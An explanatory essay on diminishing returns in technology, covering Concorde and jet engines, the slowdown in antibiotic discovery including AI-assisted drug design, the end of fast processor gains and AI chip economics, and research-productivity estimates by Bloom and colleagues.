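Civil aviation reached an economic limit at a lower speed. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, carried about 100 passengers at roughly 2,000 km/h. Grübler compares airliners by multiplying passengers by speed. On this measure, Concorde delivered about 200,000 passenger-kilometers per hour, while the Boeing 747, which carried up to 500 people at half the speed, delivered 500,000. Concorde would have needed about 250 seats to match the 747.

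This measure leaves out fuel, ticket prices and the value of a passenger's time, so it can't fully explain why Concorde failed commercially. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than subsonic airliners. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flights over land because of their sonic booms, which ruled out many potentially profitable routes. Cheaper fuel or richer passengers could have eased the economic limit, and a new law could have eased the political one, but neither would have changed the physical limit set by the heat of the air entering a jet engine.

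Airlines and manufacturers turned to improving fuel economy and reducing noise instead. For the same thrust, a large fan that pushes a lot of air slowly needs less energy than a small jet that pushes a little air fast. Accelerating 10 kg of air to 300 meters per second produces the same momentum as accelerating 30 kg to 100 meters per second but takes three times as much energy. This favors wide engines on aircraft that fly below the speed of sound.

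Those wider engines also exceeded a forecast limit on thrust. Grübler had fitted an S-curve to the thrust of jet engines, with a ceiling of 29,000 kilograms-force, and expected future work to improve efficiency rather than power. But airlines came to prefer long-distance planes with two very large engines, which need less fuel and maintenance than four smaller ones. The GE90-115B, which entered service on the Boeing 777 in 2004, produces about 52,000 kilograms-force, nearly twice Grübler's ceiling, though the 777 flies no faster than the 747.

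## Why did the discovery of antibiotics slow down?

Researchers discovered ten classes of antibiotics between 1940 and 1969, but only two in the next thirty years. A class is a family of drugs with a similar chemical structure. Bacteria that resist one member often resist the others, so doctors need new classes as well as new drugs. Discovery slowed because researchers had already found the common antibiotics. Rare ones took far more searching, and the methods that companies tried next also worked poorly. Nobody has found a limit on the number of antibiotics comparable to the physical limit on a propeller aircraft's speed. Weak sales later drove many companies out of the field, but discovery had already slowed by then.

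### Screening soil bacteria

Many soil bacteria make chemicals that stop other microbes from growing. Around 1939 Selman Waksman, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, began searching for these chemicals systematically. He grew colonies of soil bacteria on a plate of agar, a nutrient jelly, and covered them with a second layer containing a test microbe. A clear ring around a colony meant it was making something that stopped the test microbe. Waksman concentrated on the streptomycetes, part of a larger group of bacteria called actinomycetes. He screened well over 10,000 strains, according to *Antibiotic Discovery*, a history of the field. One early find, streptothricin, was too toxic to use as a drug, but in 1943 his laboratory found streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis.

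The pharmaceutical industry copied the method. *The Diverse Search for Synthetic, Semisynthetic and Natural Product Antibiotics* lists twelve American companies that made natural antibiotics in the 1940s and 1950s, including Merck, Pfizer and Eli Lilly. Lewis (2013), in *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*, gives dates for 14 classes, which add up as follows:

| Decade | Classes discovered | Classes introduced as drugs |
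|---|---|---|
| 1920s | 1 | 0 |
| 1930s | 1 | 2 |
| 1940s | 5 | 2 |
| 1950s | 3 | 4 |
| 1960s | 2 | 1 |
| 1970s | 0 | 0 |
| 1980s | 1 | 0 |
| 1990s | 1 | 1 |
| 2000s | 0 | 2 |
| 2010–2012 | 0 | 2 |

Three of the five classes introduced since the late 1990s were discovered before 1970, so the apparent recovery in the right-hand column comes mostly from older discoveries. Companies had passed over several of these older classes as unattractive and returned to them decades later because they had nothing better.

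Counting new drugs instead of new classes would make the slowdown look milder. From the 1960s on, chemists kept altering known antibiotics to get around resistance, and the penicillin family is now reaching its fourth generation of modified drugs.

### The same compounds again and again

If a fraction p of strains makes a compound, researchers have to test 1/p strains on average to find it once. Clardy, Fischbach and Walsh (2006), in *New antibiotics from bacterial natural products*, collect estimates of p for actinomycetes, mostly from the work of the microbiologist Richard Baltz. The last two columns follow from those estimates:

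| Compound | Share of strains that make it | Strains tested per find | Finds in 10 million strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streptothricin | 22.5% | 4 | 2,250,000 |
| Streptomycin | 1.25% | 80 | 125,000 |
| Tetracycline | 0.4% | 250 | 40,000 |
| Vancomycin | 0.0015% | 67,000 | 150 |
| Erythromycin | 0.0005% | 200,000 | 50 |
| Daptomycin | 0.00001% | 10,000,000 | 1 |

Rarity alone would have raised the cost of finding each new compound, and the common compounds raised it further. A clear ring on a plate shows that a colony makes an antibiotic but not which one. Merck estimated in 1958 that about 2,500 of every 10,000 strains make an antibiotic, and that 2,415 of those make streptothricin, streptomycin or tetracycline. By that estimate, about 97% of the rings came from one of three compounds that chemists already had.

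To find that out, they usually had to purify the compound and analyze it, which is much slower than looking for rings. Lewis estimates that a laboratory can test tens of thousands of colonies a week. At 50,000 a week, testing ten million strains would take about four years, and the staff would have to recognize and discard some 12,000 known antibiotics every week. Searches still turn up known antibiotics. *Effective approaches to discover new microbial metabolites in a large strain library* recently tested about 11,000 extracts against two dangerous hospital bacteria. Among the extracts it identified, the most frequent find was streptothricin and its relatives.

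A single company was unlikely to find the rarest compounds. If a fraction p of strains produce a compound, the chance of finding it at least once in n strains is 1 − (1 − p)^n. According to Lewis, a large company typically had a collection of about 50,000 strains. The chance of finding a compound in a collection that size is 53% for vancomycin, 22% for erythromycin and 0.5% for something as rare as daptomycin. Baltz estimated that researchers would have to examine about ten million strains to find the next useful class of antibiotics.

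These estimates are rough. Lewis's own figures are lower for the three common compounds and twice as high for daptomycin. Researchers estimated the frequency of each rarer compound from the number of strains the industry had tested by the time someone found it, and a single find in ten million strains is compatible with a true frequency several times higher or lower. But even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap between streptomycin and daptomycin.

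The returns from searching soil for antibiotics fell steeply even though the supply was not close to running out. Clardy and colleagues report that people have found only 1–3% of the antibiotics that streptomycetes make. They also cite a 2001 forecast by Watve and colleagues that screening at the 1995 level would turn up 15 to 20 new compounds a year for the next fifty years. At the historical rate of one marketed drug for every 25 to 50 compounds, that comes to 20 to 40 drugs, or less than one a year. Clardy and colleagues think the industry would need to test 100 million to a billion strains a year to find most of the remaining antibiotics. That is at least ten times as many each year as have been tested in the whole history of the search.

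The number of strains researchers must test to find a new antibiotic also depends on how they search. Merck scientists searched an old collection for strains that were especially good at killing bacteria whose fat-making enzyme had been weakened. They found platensimycin, which belongs to a new class of antibiotics and which earlier searches had probably ignored because its effect on ordinary bacteria was weak. Lewis takes this as a sign that new tests could find new compounds in one strain out of 10,000 to 100,000, rather than one in ten million. However, platensimycin was unstable in the body, and its prospects as a drug were uncertain.

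### GlaxoSmithKline's search for new targets

In the 1990s companies tried to find antibiotics without searching soil at all. Once biologists could read a bacterium's whole genome, they could list the proteins it needs to survive. Robots could then test hundreds of thousands of synthetic chemicals against each protein, a method called high-throughput screening.

GlaxoSmithKline ran one of the largest such programs from 1995 to 2001, and David Payne and three co-authors published the results in 2007. According to Karen Shaw's account of them in a National Academies report, the company examined 300 genes that many bacteria share and need to survive, and that have no human counterpart. Its 70 screening campaigns produced 16 hits (chemicals that act on the target) and five leads (hits good enough to develop further). Slides by Vallance (2014), who was then the company's head of research, give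 the success rate as 7%, compared with an industry average of 80% across all diseases. At the average rate, 70 campaigns would have produced 56 leads. Pfizer did no better, with four leads from 62 campaigns.

According to Lewis, this approach produced no drugs that work against a reasonable range of important bacteria. The robots found plenty of chemicals that blocked a protein in a test tube, but few could get into a living bacterium. The problem is worst with Gram-negative bacteria, which have an extra outer membrane and pumps that push out most of what leaks through. Pompliano (2007) came to the same conclusion in *Antibacterial discovery: It's not about the target*.

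The choice of chemicals made things worse. Companies had stocked their libraries with molecules that suit human cells and can be swallowed as pills, and Lewis suspects that selecting for these traits excluded some of the few molecules that could enter bacteria. In the 1930s Gerhard Domagk found the first sulfa drug by testing dyes, probably no more than several hundred, in infected mice. The industry later screened about ten million compounds and found almost no new antibiotics. The main exception is bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug approved in 2012, which came from a test on whole living bacteria.

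So working faster did not help while researchers were testing for the wrong property. Lewis proposed working out what allows a molecule to enter bacteria and choosing chemicals accordingly. GARDP, a nonprofit that develops antibiotics, later tried something similar. Bradford (2024) recounts in *48,015 → 0* that GARDP's researchers and their partners selected 48,015 compounds, most of them by rules for entering Gram-negative cells, and tested them on two highly resistant species. They confirmed two hits but got no leads. This was a hard test because those species are among the most difficult to kill. GARDP has since screened another 192,000 compounds, and in April 2024 it was still pursuing 22 of 70 projects.

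### Low sales and restricted use

Many people in the field blame the market instead. Patients take an antibiotic for days but may take a cholesterol drug for life. Doctors also hold new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, which limits sales just when a company needs to recover its costs.

Achaogen, a Californian company, is the standard example. It spent 15 years developing antibiotics, and in June 2018 American regulators approved its first, plazomicin, for complicated urinary tract infections. BioCentury's *Achaogen files for bankruptcy amid continued headwinds for antibiotic developers* reports that the drug earned $800,000 between July and the end of December. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Sales of rival drugs for similar infections varied widely. CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics* reports that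 in the twelve months to the end of January 2019, one brought in an estimated $92.7 million and another $7.9 million.

Achaogen's failure shows that a company can get a useful antibiotic approved and still go under. It explains little about why discovery slowed, because Achaogen's drug, plazomicin, is a modified member of the streptomycin class, which dates from 1943. The market explanation also doesn't fit the timing, since new classes became scarce in the 1960s and 1970s, decades before Achaogen's troubles. Large companies were still willing to pay for the search in later years, when GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and AstraZeneca ran 197 screening campaigns between them. Lewis points out that the best-selling antibiotic of his time earned $2.5 billion a year, which he considers attractive enough if a company has a realistic chance of finding such a drug.

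The two explanations reinforce each other. Bradford cites an internal estimate from CARB-X, which funds early antibiotic research, that it takes about 1,000 basic research projects to yield one high-impact treatment. At that rate, a company needs either very large sales or a much cheaper way to search, and new antibiotics offer neither. The field also loses expertise when companies leave. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Researcher Explains Challenges in Finding Novel Antibiotics*, Baltz says that most of the people who worked on natural antibiotics have retired or died. Part of today's shortage therefore comes from reduced effort, as with piston-engined aircraft after jets arrived, but the effort fell largely because the search no longer produced enough to justify it.

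### Eroom's law

Drug research as a whole became more expensive over the same decades. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. In a later essay for the OECD, Scannell puts the total fall by 2010 at roughly a hundredfold. Meanwhile, research tools improved greatly. The cost of reading DNA, for example, fell faster than the cost of computing.

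According to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, the 2012 paper proposed four main causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem: a new drug has to improve on all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap, as though every new song had to compete with a free Beatles catalog. The old drugs make undiscovered ones less valuable even if they are no harder to find, so this problem differs from running out of easy discoveries. Lewis notes that most patients have infections that existing drugs can still treat, so antibiotics face this problem even though resistance makes old drugs less effective.

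Scannell and colleagues also blamed cautious regulators, who tighten the rules after a drug harms people and rarely loosen them, so each approval takes more testing. The third cause they gave was the habit of spending more on research by adding staff and projects without checking whether they help. The last was too much faith in basic biology and brute-force screening at the expense of older methods, such as testing chemicals on whole animals. GlaxoSmithKline's 70 campaigns are a good example of this last cause.

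Only some of these causes involve promising molecules becoming harder to find. If regulators demanded larger trials, approvals per dollar would fall even if chemists found such molecules as easily as before. Scannell and colleagues offered their list to prompt a more systematic analysis, so it does not establish how much each cause contributed.

The decline then stopped. In 2020, Scannell and other researchers reported that approvals per dollar had begun to rise after about 2010. One likely reason is that companies moved toward rare diseases and cancers with known genetic causes, where new drugs face few good older competitors and regulators accept smaller trials. Approvals per dollar may have improved more than medicine did, since a drug for a few thousand patients counts as much as one for millions. But a forecast that extended the sixty-year trend would have wrongly predicted another halving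 by 2019.

Antibiotics benefited little from this recovery. Bradford cites a 2024 review of drugs in development against Gram-negative bacteria, in which no drug in phase 2 or 3 human trials was a new chemical type.

### Recent discoveries and AI-assisted searches

Regulators recently approved zoliflodacin and gepotidacin for gonorrhea, the first new classes of antibiotic for that infection in more than thirty years. Both came from conventional research, gepotidacin at GlaxoSmithKline (now GSK). In Technology Networks' *AI Identifies New Compounds To Combat Drug-Resistant Gonorrhea*, the physician Melis Anahtar warns that resistance to gonorrhea drugs has typically developed within five to ten years of their wide adoption.

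Other celebrated finds have stalled. In 2015 researchers announced teixobactin, which they found by growing soil bacteria that don't survive on ordinary plates. In 2020 a team using AI announced halicin, which kills a wide range of bacteria in the laboratory. Bradford reports that by April 2024 teixobactin had not advanced in the clinic, and halicin lacked other properties that a drug needs.

AI-assisted searches usually begin with laboratory tests on living bacteria. Anahtar and her colleagues, for example, tested 38,650 molecules on the gonorrhea bacterium and trained a model on the results to predict which untested molecules would stop the bacterium from growing. A molecule that cannot enter the cell is recorded as a failure in this kind of training data, whereas it could pass GlaxoSmithKline's tests on isolated proteins.

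In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology went further and used AI to design molecules that nobody had made before. Technology Networks' *AI-Designed Antibiotics Show Promise Against Drug-Resistant Bacteria* describes the team's two searches. For gonorrhea, the programs generated about 7 million candidates and the team picked 80 to make, but chemists managed to make only two. One of these, NG1, worked in infected mice. For MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium that often infects the skin, the programs generated more than 29 million candidates. The team picked about 90, chemists made 22, and six were strongly active. One of the six, DN1, cleared skin infections in mice.

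Six out of 22 is a far better rate than GARDP's two out of 48,015, though the comparison overstates the AI's advantage because MRSA lacks the outer membrane that protects GARDP's two species. NG1 is arguably the more interesting result, because the gonorrhea bacterium does have that membrane and NG1 seems to attack a protein that no existing antibiotic targets. Neither compound had entered human trials in August 2025, and TVC News' *AI Designs 2 New Antibiotics For Drug-Resistant Superbugs* reported that refining them first could take up to two years. AI had made it much easier to propose molecules, but chemists still had to make them, and doctors would still have to show that they were safe.

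One AI-designed treatment has already reached a patient, though it is a virus rather than an antibiotic. In October 2026 the company Radical Numerics announced that doctors had treated one person's drug-resistant *E. coli* infection with phages, viruses that infect bacteria. The company's AI model had redesigned the part of the virus that attaches to the bacterium. American regulators allowed the treatment outside a clinical trial, under rules for seriously ill patients. The phages killed the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but the company has not disclosed what happened to the patient, according to IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?*

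## Why did processors stop getting faster at the old rate?

Chip designers reached a physical limit, unlike antibiotic researchers, who found fewer new classes without reaching one. From 1986 until about 2003, an unchanged program ran roughly 50% faster on each new year's processors. Around 2005, engineers found they could no longer lower the voltage of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip) as they shrank them, so chips running much faster would have overheated. Processors now get only a few percent faster at a single task each year. Computing as a whole has kept improving, though. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023.

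### Four measures of progress

Moore's law began as a 1965 prediction by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that transistor counts would double every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Hennessy and Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* reports that Intel's processors began to fall behind Moore's prediction around 2000 and were about 15-fold short of it by 2018. That gap implies that transistor counts doubled about every three and a half years over that period.

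The largest chips from other companies have stayed closer to the old schedule. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and doubling that number every two years gives about 220 billion in 2024. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from that year, has 208 billion. But the B200 joins two large pieces of silicon, so its count exaggerates the progress in density, or transistors per square millimeter.

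Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. It rose by an average of about 30% a year from 1971 to 2004, from 740,000 to 3.8 billion. Over the next twenty years it rose by an average of 2.5% a year, and Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 billion in short bursts.

Performance on a single task depends on more than the clock:

Time per program = instructions × clock cycles per instruction × seconds per cycle

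In the 1980s, Hennessy, Patterson and others designed processors with simpler instructions. Rival chips needed only about 75% as many instructions for the same program but took five to six times as many cycles for each, so the simpler designs were about four times as fast. Hennessy and Patterson chart the best performance on a standard set of programs over forty years. The last column follows from their growth rates:

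| Period | Growth per year | Gain over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 5-fold |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1,200-fold |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 5-fold |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 1.6-fold |
| 2015–2018 | 3% | 1.1-fold |

If growth of 52% a year had continued after 2003, processors in 2018 would have been about 60 times as fast as they actually were. Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, puts the latest rate of growth at 2–3% a year.

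Hennessy (2020) notes that the cost of a transistor had begun to fall more slowly. But the cost of a calculation on AI chips has kept falling quickly, because designers found ways to get more arithmetic out of each transistor.

### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained why smaller transistors could run faster without making a chip hotter. A switching transistor uses power according to this formula:

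Power = C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, the electric charge the transistor stores per volt. V is the voltage and f is the clock speed.

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 70% of its former size. Its area halves, so twice as many fit on the chip. Its capacitance falls to 70%. They can also cut the voltage to 70%, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor (voltage divided by distance) as strong as before. Current has less far to travel, so the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. The table compares this with a shrink in which the voltage stays the same:

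| | Before | Shrink with lower voltage | Shrink with the same voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Clock speed | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transistors per mm² | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per mm² | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the lower voltage, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, for the same power, or 2.8 times as much computation per watt. A speaker quoted by insideHPC also gives 2.8 for those generations, and about 1.3 for each generation since.

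The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. Each one switches on at a threshold voltage, but a little current gets through even below the threshold because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross. That energy depends on temperature, so shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce it. At room temperature, leakage rises at least tenfold for every 60 millivolts engineers take off the threshold, so lowering the threshold from 300 to 200 millivolts multiplies leakage by at least 46.

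A US advisory body, the National Research Council (2011), put the lowest workable threshold voltage at 200 to 300 millivolts and said the supply voltage has to be at least three times as high, or 0.6 to 0.9 volts. Chips ran at 5 volts in the 1980s and at a little over 1 volt by 2005, so engineers had already made most of the possible cuts in voltage.

If chipmakers had kept raising the clock speed, power per square millimeter would have doubled with each generation. After five generations, a 100-watt chip would have drawn 3,200 watts. Transistors could have switched faster, but heat set the practical limit. Enthusiasts who cool chips with liquid helium have run them at more than 9 billion cycles per second. The National Research Council dates the stall in performance growth to 2004, while Hennessy and Patterson write that Dennard scaling weakened markedly in 2007 and had almost ended by 2012.

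### The cost of guessing ahead

Designers also sped up single tasks by having the processor work on many instructions at once, but this method was giving diminishing returns at about the same time. It requires the processor to identify which instructions come next. Hennessy and Patterson describe a modern core with up to 60 instructions in progress. About 15 of them are branches, where the program takes one of two paths depending on an earlier result. The core predicts the path and discards the work if the prediction is wrong.

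A processor has to predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time to get all 15 right 90% of the time, since 0.993^15 is about 0.90. Few ordinary programs are that predictable. On a set of test programs, an Intel Core i7 discarded an average of 19% of the instructions it carried out. Looking further ahead would have required more predictions at once and wasted more energy, so extra transistors added less and less speed.

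### Several cores and Amdahl's law

Chipmakers began putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) attributes this shift directly to the limit on power. Two slower cores can do more work per watt than one fast core if programmers can divide the work between them.

Often they can divide only part of it. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the undivided part limits the gain. If a fraction s of the original running time has to proceed one step at a time, n cores speed up the program by a factor of

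1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Take a program that needs 100 minutes on one core and has 10 minutes of work that nobody can divide:

| Cores | Minutes | Speed-up | Speed-up if only 1 minute is indivisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Going from 16 cores to 64 saves about four minutes. With 64 cores, about 86% of the chip's capacity is idle, and idle cores may still draw power. These diminishing returns have a true ceiling, which a programmer can calculate in advance.

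Amdahl's law assumes a fixed task, but people with more cores often take on bigger ones, and the part that can't be split among cores may grow more slowly than the rest. A weather service, for example, can use extra cores to divide its map into smaller squares. Extra cores therefore helped some users far more than others.

### Graphics processors and AI chips

Graphics processing units (GPUs) take the same approach much further. They contain thousands of simple arithmetic units that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. Engineers designed them to compute the colors of pixels, but neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, need similar arithmetic. Training one is mostly matrix multiplication, which consists of huge numbers of multiplications and additions that a chip can do at the same time.

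Hennessy and Patterson explain that such specialized chips use less energy because they can fetch one instruction for many calculations, whereas a general-purpose core spends much of its power on fetching instructions and guessing which ones will come next. Specialized chips can also move data less, which saves energy because reading from a small on-chip memory can take about 200 times as much energy as adding two whole numbers.

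Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in use since 2015, could do 65,536 multiplications and additions per clock cycle. On six common tasks in Google's data centers, it ran trained neural networks 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor and did more than 80 times as much work per watt. Part of the advantage came from using less precise numbers, stored in 8 bits instead of the usual 32 or 64.

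Lower precision has since helped AI chips in general. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many calculations a chip can do per second. AI developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 to 4 takes three halvings, which would make a chip about eight times faster. Developers cannot repeat this for long, because a number needs at least one bit, and Epoch AI thinks they have already taken most of the easy gains. In older data, Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had risen by only about 20% a year, and that the rest of the speedup came from lower precision and circuits built for matrix multiplication.

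Researchers have also turned to the connection between a chip and its memory. The course text *Dennard scaling* notes that sending two numbers across a chip now takes more power than doing simple arithmetic with them. In advanced packaging, manufacturers place the processor and stacks of fast memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which makes the connections short and dense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains that ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections for today's leading AI chips.

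Packaging and memory also limited how many AI chips the industry could make in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the most advanced silicon for logic chips.

### What AI chips cost to make, buy and run

Epoch AI estimates that making those four companies' AI chips cost about $53 billion in 2025, excluding networking, cooling and buildings. By the end of the year, memory accounted for 63% of the cost of components, up from 52% in early 2024, and the chips that do the calculations for only 13–14%. Dividing the calculating chips' share of the cost by the roughly 400,000 wafers the companies used gives a price of very roughly $18,000 per wafer, a disc of silicon that yields dozens of large chips. Epoch AI had to assume wafer prices in its calculations, so this is not an independent estimate.

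The chips themselves have become more expensive to buy. Nvidia's leading AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the newer one did 17 times as much computation per dollar. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 of 2025 cost about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 chip and delivered roughly 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar was therefore about 37 times as high, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

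Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a margin of error from 36% to 66%. The estimate is for the average chip sold, weighted by spending. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, and those first eighteen months alone might have looked like a plateau. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation.

The measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to lower precision does not by itself raise a chip's score. But the measure uses the makers' stated peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay to have them made, which excludes the profit margin an outside buyer would pay.

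Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that it doubles about every two years, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) also gives 40% a year. If a chip generation lasts two years, the 1.3-fold gain per generation since the end of Dennard scaling comes to only 14% a year. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better designs.

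Total electricity use has still risen. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, spending must grow by about 68%. Computation per watt and per dollar improve at similar rates, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as before, and electricity use grows with spending. By late 2025, AI data centers could draw tens of gigawatts.

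### Faster software on the same chip

Programmers can also speed up a task without new hardware. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, multiplied two large matrices with a simple program in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run. The program took about seven hours. Rewriting it in C, a language closer to the machine, made it 47 times as fast. Dividing the work among the processor's cores sped it up by a further factor of about 7, and arranging the data to suit the chip's memory by another 20. Using instructions that carry out 16 operations at once gave a further factor of about 9. The last version finished in less than half a second, more than 60,000 times as fast as the first.

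Hennessy and Patterson acknowledge that the example exaggerates what most users could gain. Few people who need speed would multiply matrices in plain Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) ran a similar test and found that a standard software library was already about 3,000 times as fast as plain Python. Hennessy and Patterson still think many programs could run 100 to 1,000 times faster.

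Much of this waste builds up because programmers adapt existing software instead of writing it from scratch. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of twenty layers of adapted code, each 80% as efficient as a custom version. Since 0.8^20 is about 0.012, the resulting program runs at about 1% of the possible speed.

Software has limits too. The fastest matrix program already used about 40% of the processor's theoretical peak, so it could run at most 2.5 times faster on that machine by the same method. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains from software, algorithms and hardware design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and to meet diminishing returns.

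AI systems still seem to have room for improvement of this kind. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 must come from something other than faster arithmetic, such as better software or quicker access to memory.

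### Which tasks still get faster

Clock speed followed an S-curve that leveled off for a physical reason, and single-task performance flattened with it. Computation per dollar kept growing because engineers could improve other parts of the system, but each advance took more research. By the estimate in the first section, research effort on chips had risen 18-fold by 2014. Some of the newer methods, such as cutting numerical precision, can be repeated only a few more times at most.

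The gains also reach fewer kinds of program. A neural network can use thousands of arithmetic units at once, and AI companies spend enough to justify designing chips for it. A program that needs the result of each step before it can begin the next runs almost no faster on those units. If processors improve by 3% a year, such a program takes more than twenty years to double in speed, compared with about twenty months in the 1990s.

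## Does each new idea cost more research than the last?

In most fields economists have measured, each new idea takes more research than the last, if an "idea" means whatever improves a technology by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues found that the research needed for the same percentage growth had risen steeply in computer chips, most crops, medicine and the United States economy as a whole. Each doubling of chip density has made research only slightly harder, even though chips are famous for needing ever more researchers. Critics dispute how Bloom and colleagues counted both researchers and ideas. Economists who use patents to count ideas find that a research dollar buys more patents than it did in the 1970s.

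### The equation

Bloom and colleagues split growth into two parts:

Growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The equation follows from the definition of research productivity, so the interesting question is whether that productivity stays constant. In a 1990 model that later won him a Nobel Prize, the economist Paul Romer assumed that it does. A fixed number of researchers could then keep an economy growing at 3% a year forever, and twice as many would raise growth to 6%. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, objected in 1995 that research had expanded enormously without any such acceleration. He and others proposed that research gets harder as technology improves:

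Growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

A is the level the technology has reached, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β (beta) sets how fast research gets harder. If β is 0, research productivity never changes, as in Romer's model. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves research productivity, so the same percentage growth takes twice as many researchers. If β is 2, it takes four times as many.

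To keep growth steady, research effort has to grow β times as fast as the level of technology, A. If effort stops growing, progress slows, but A keeps rising, and the formula sets no upper limit on it.

### The chip calculation

Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of the technology gives β. For chips, the 18-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014 means that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, while transistor counts grew by an assumed 35% a year:

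β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2

Each doubling of density therefore makes the next one about 15% harder, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. Chips doubled in density almost 22 times in those 43 years, and 15% compounded over 22 doublings is roughly a 20-fold rise. This matches the measured 18-fold rise apart from rounding.

If chip companies had instead kept their research effort at the 1971 level, the equation with β at 0.2 implies that density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with more than three-millionfold on the assumed 35% trend. Density would still have been growing by almost 9% a year in 2014.

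The equation also gives the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In this simple model, r is 1/β in the long run, or about 5 for chips. If β were 2, doubling total research would improve the technology by only half a doubling, or about 41%.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

The table gives the main results from the 2017 version of the study. The half-life is the time it takes research productivity to fall by half.

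| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Half-life in years | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | – | −0.9 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | – |
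| Heart disease, per publication | 1968–2011 | −3.7% | 19 | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | 10 | – |
| All cancers, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 | – |

Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the economy as a whole, but per doubling, chips have by far the mildest diminishing returns of any field in the table where research got harder. At a β of 3.4, doubling the productivity of the whole economy makes further growth more than ten times as hard. Chip research lost productivity quickly because the technology advanced so quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for computing grew fast enough to make the extra research worth paying for.

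The comparison isn't entirely fair, because β depends on what one measures. Tracking the width of a transistor instead of the number that fit in a given area would halve the measured growth rate for the same progress. That would raise β from 0.2 to 0.4, which is still only about a tenth of the figure for most crops.

For crops, Bloom and colleagues measured output as harvest per acre and effort as public and private research spending. Yields of the four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table combines research on better seeds with research on protecting crops from pests and weeds. Counting only seed research makes the decline much steeper for corn, at 9.9% a year with a β of 7.2, and turns cotton's apparent improvement into a decline of 3.4% a year.

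Cotton's result therefore depends on which data are used, and some of those data are rough. Bloom, Jones and colleagues had no direct figures for how companies divided crop-protection research among the crops, so they averaged three related measures (*Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, 2019).

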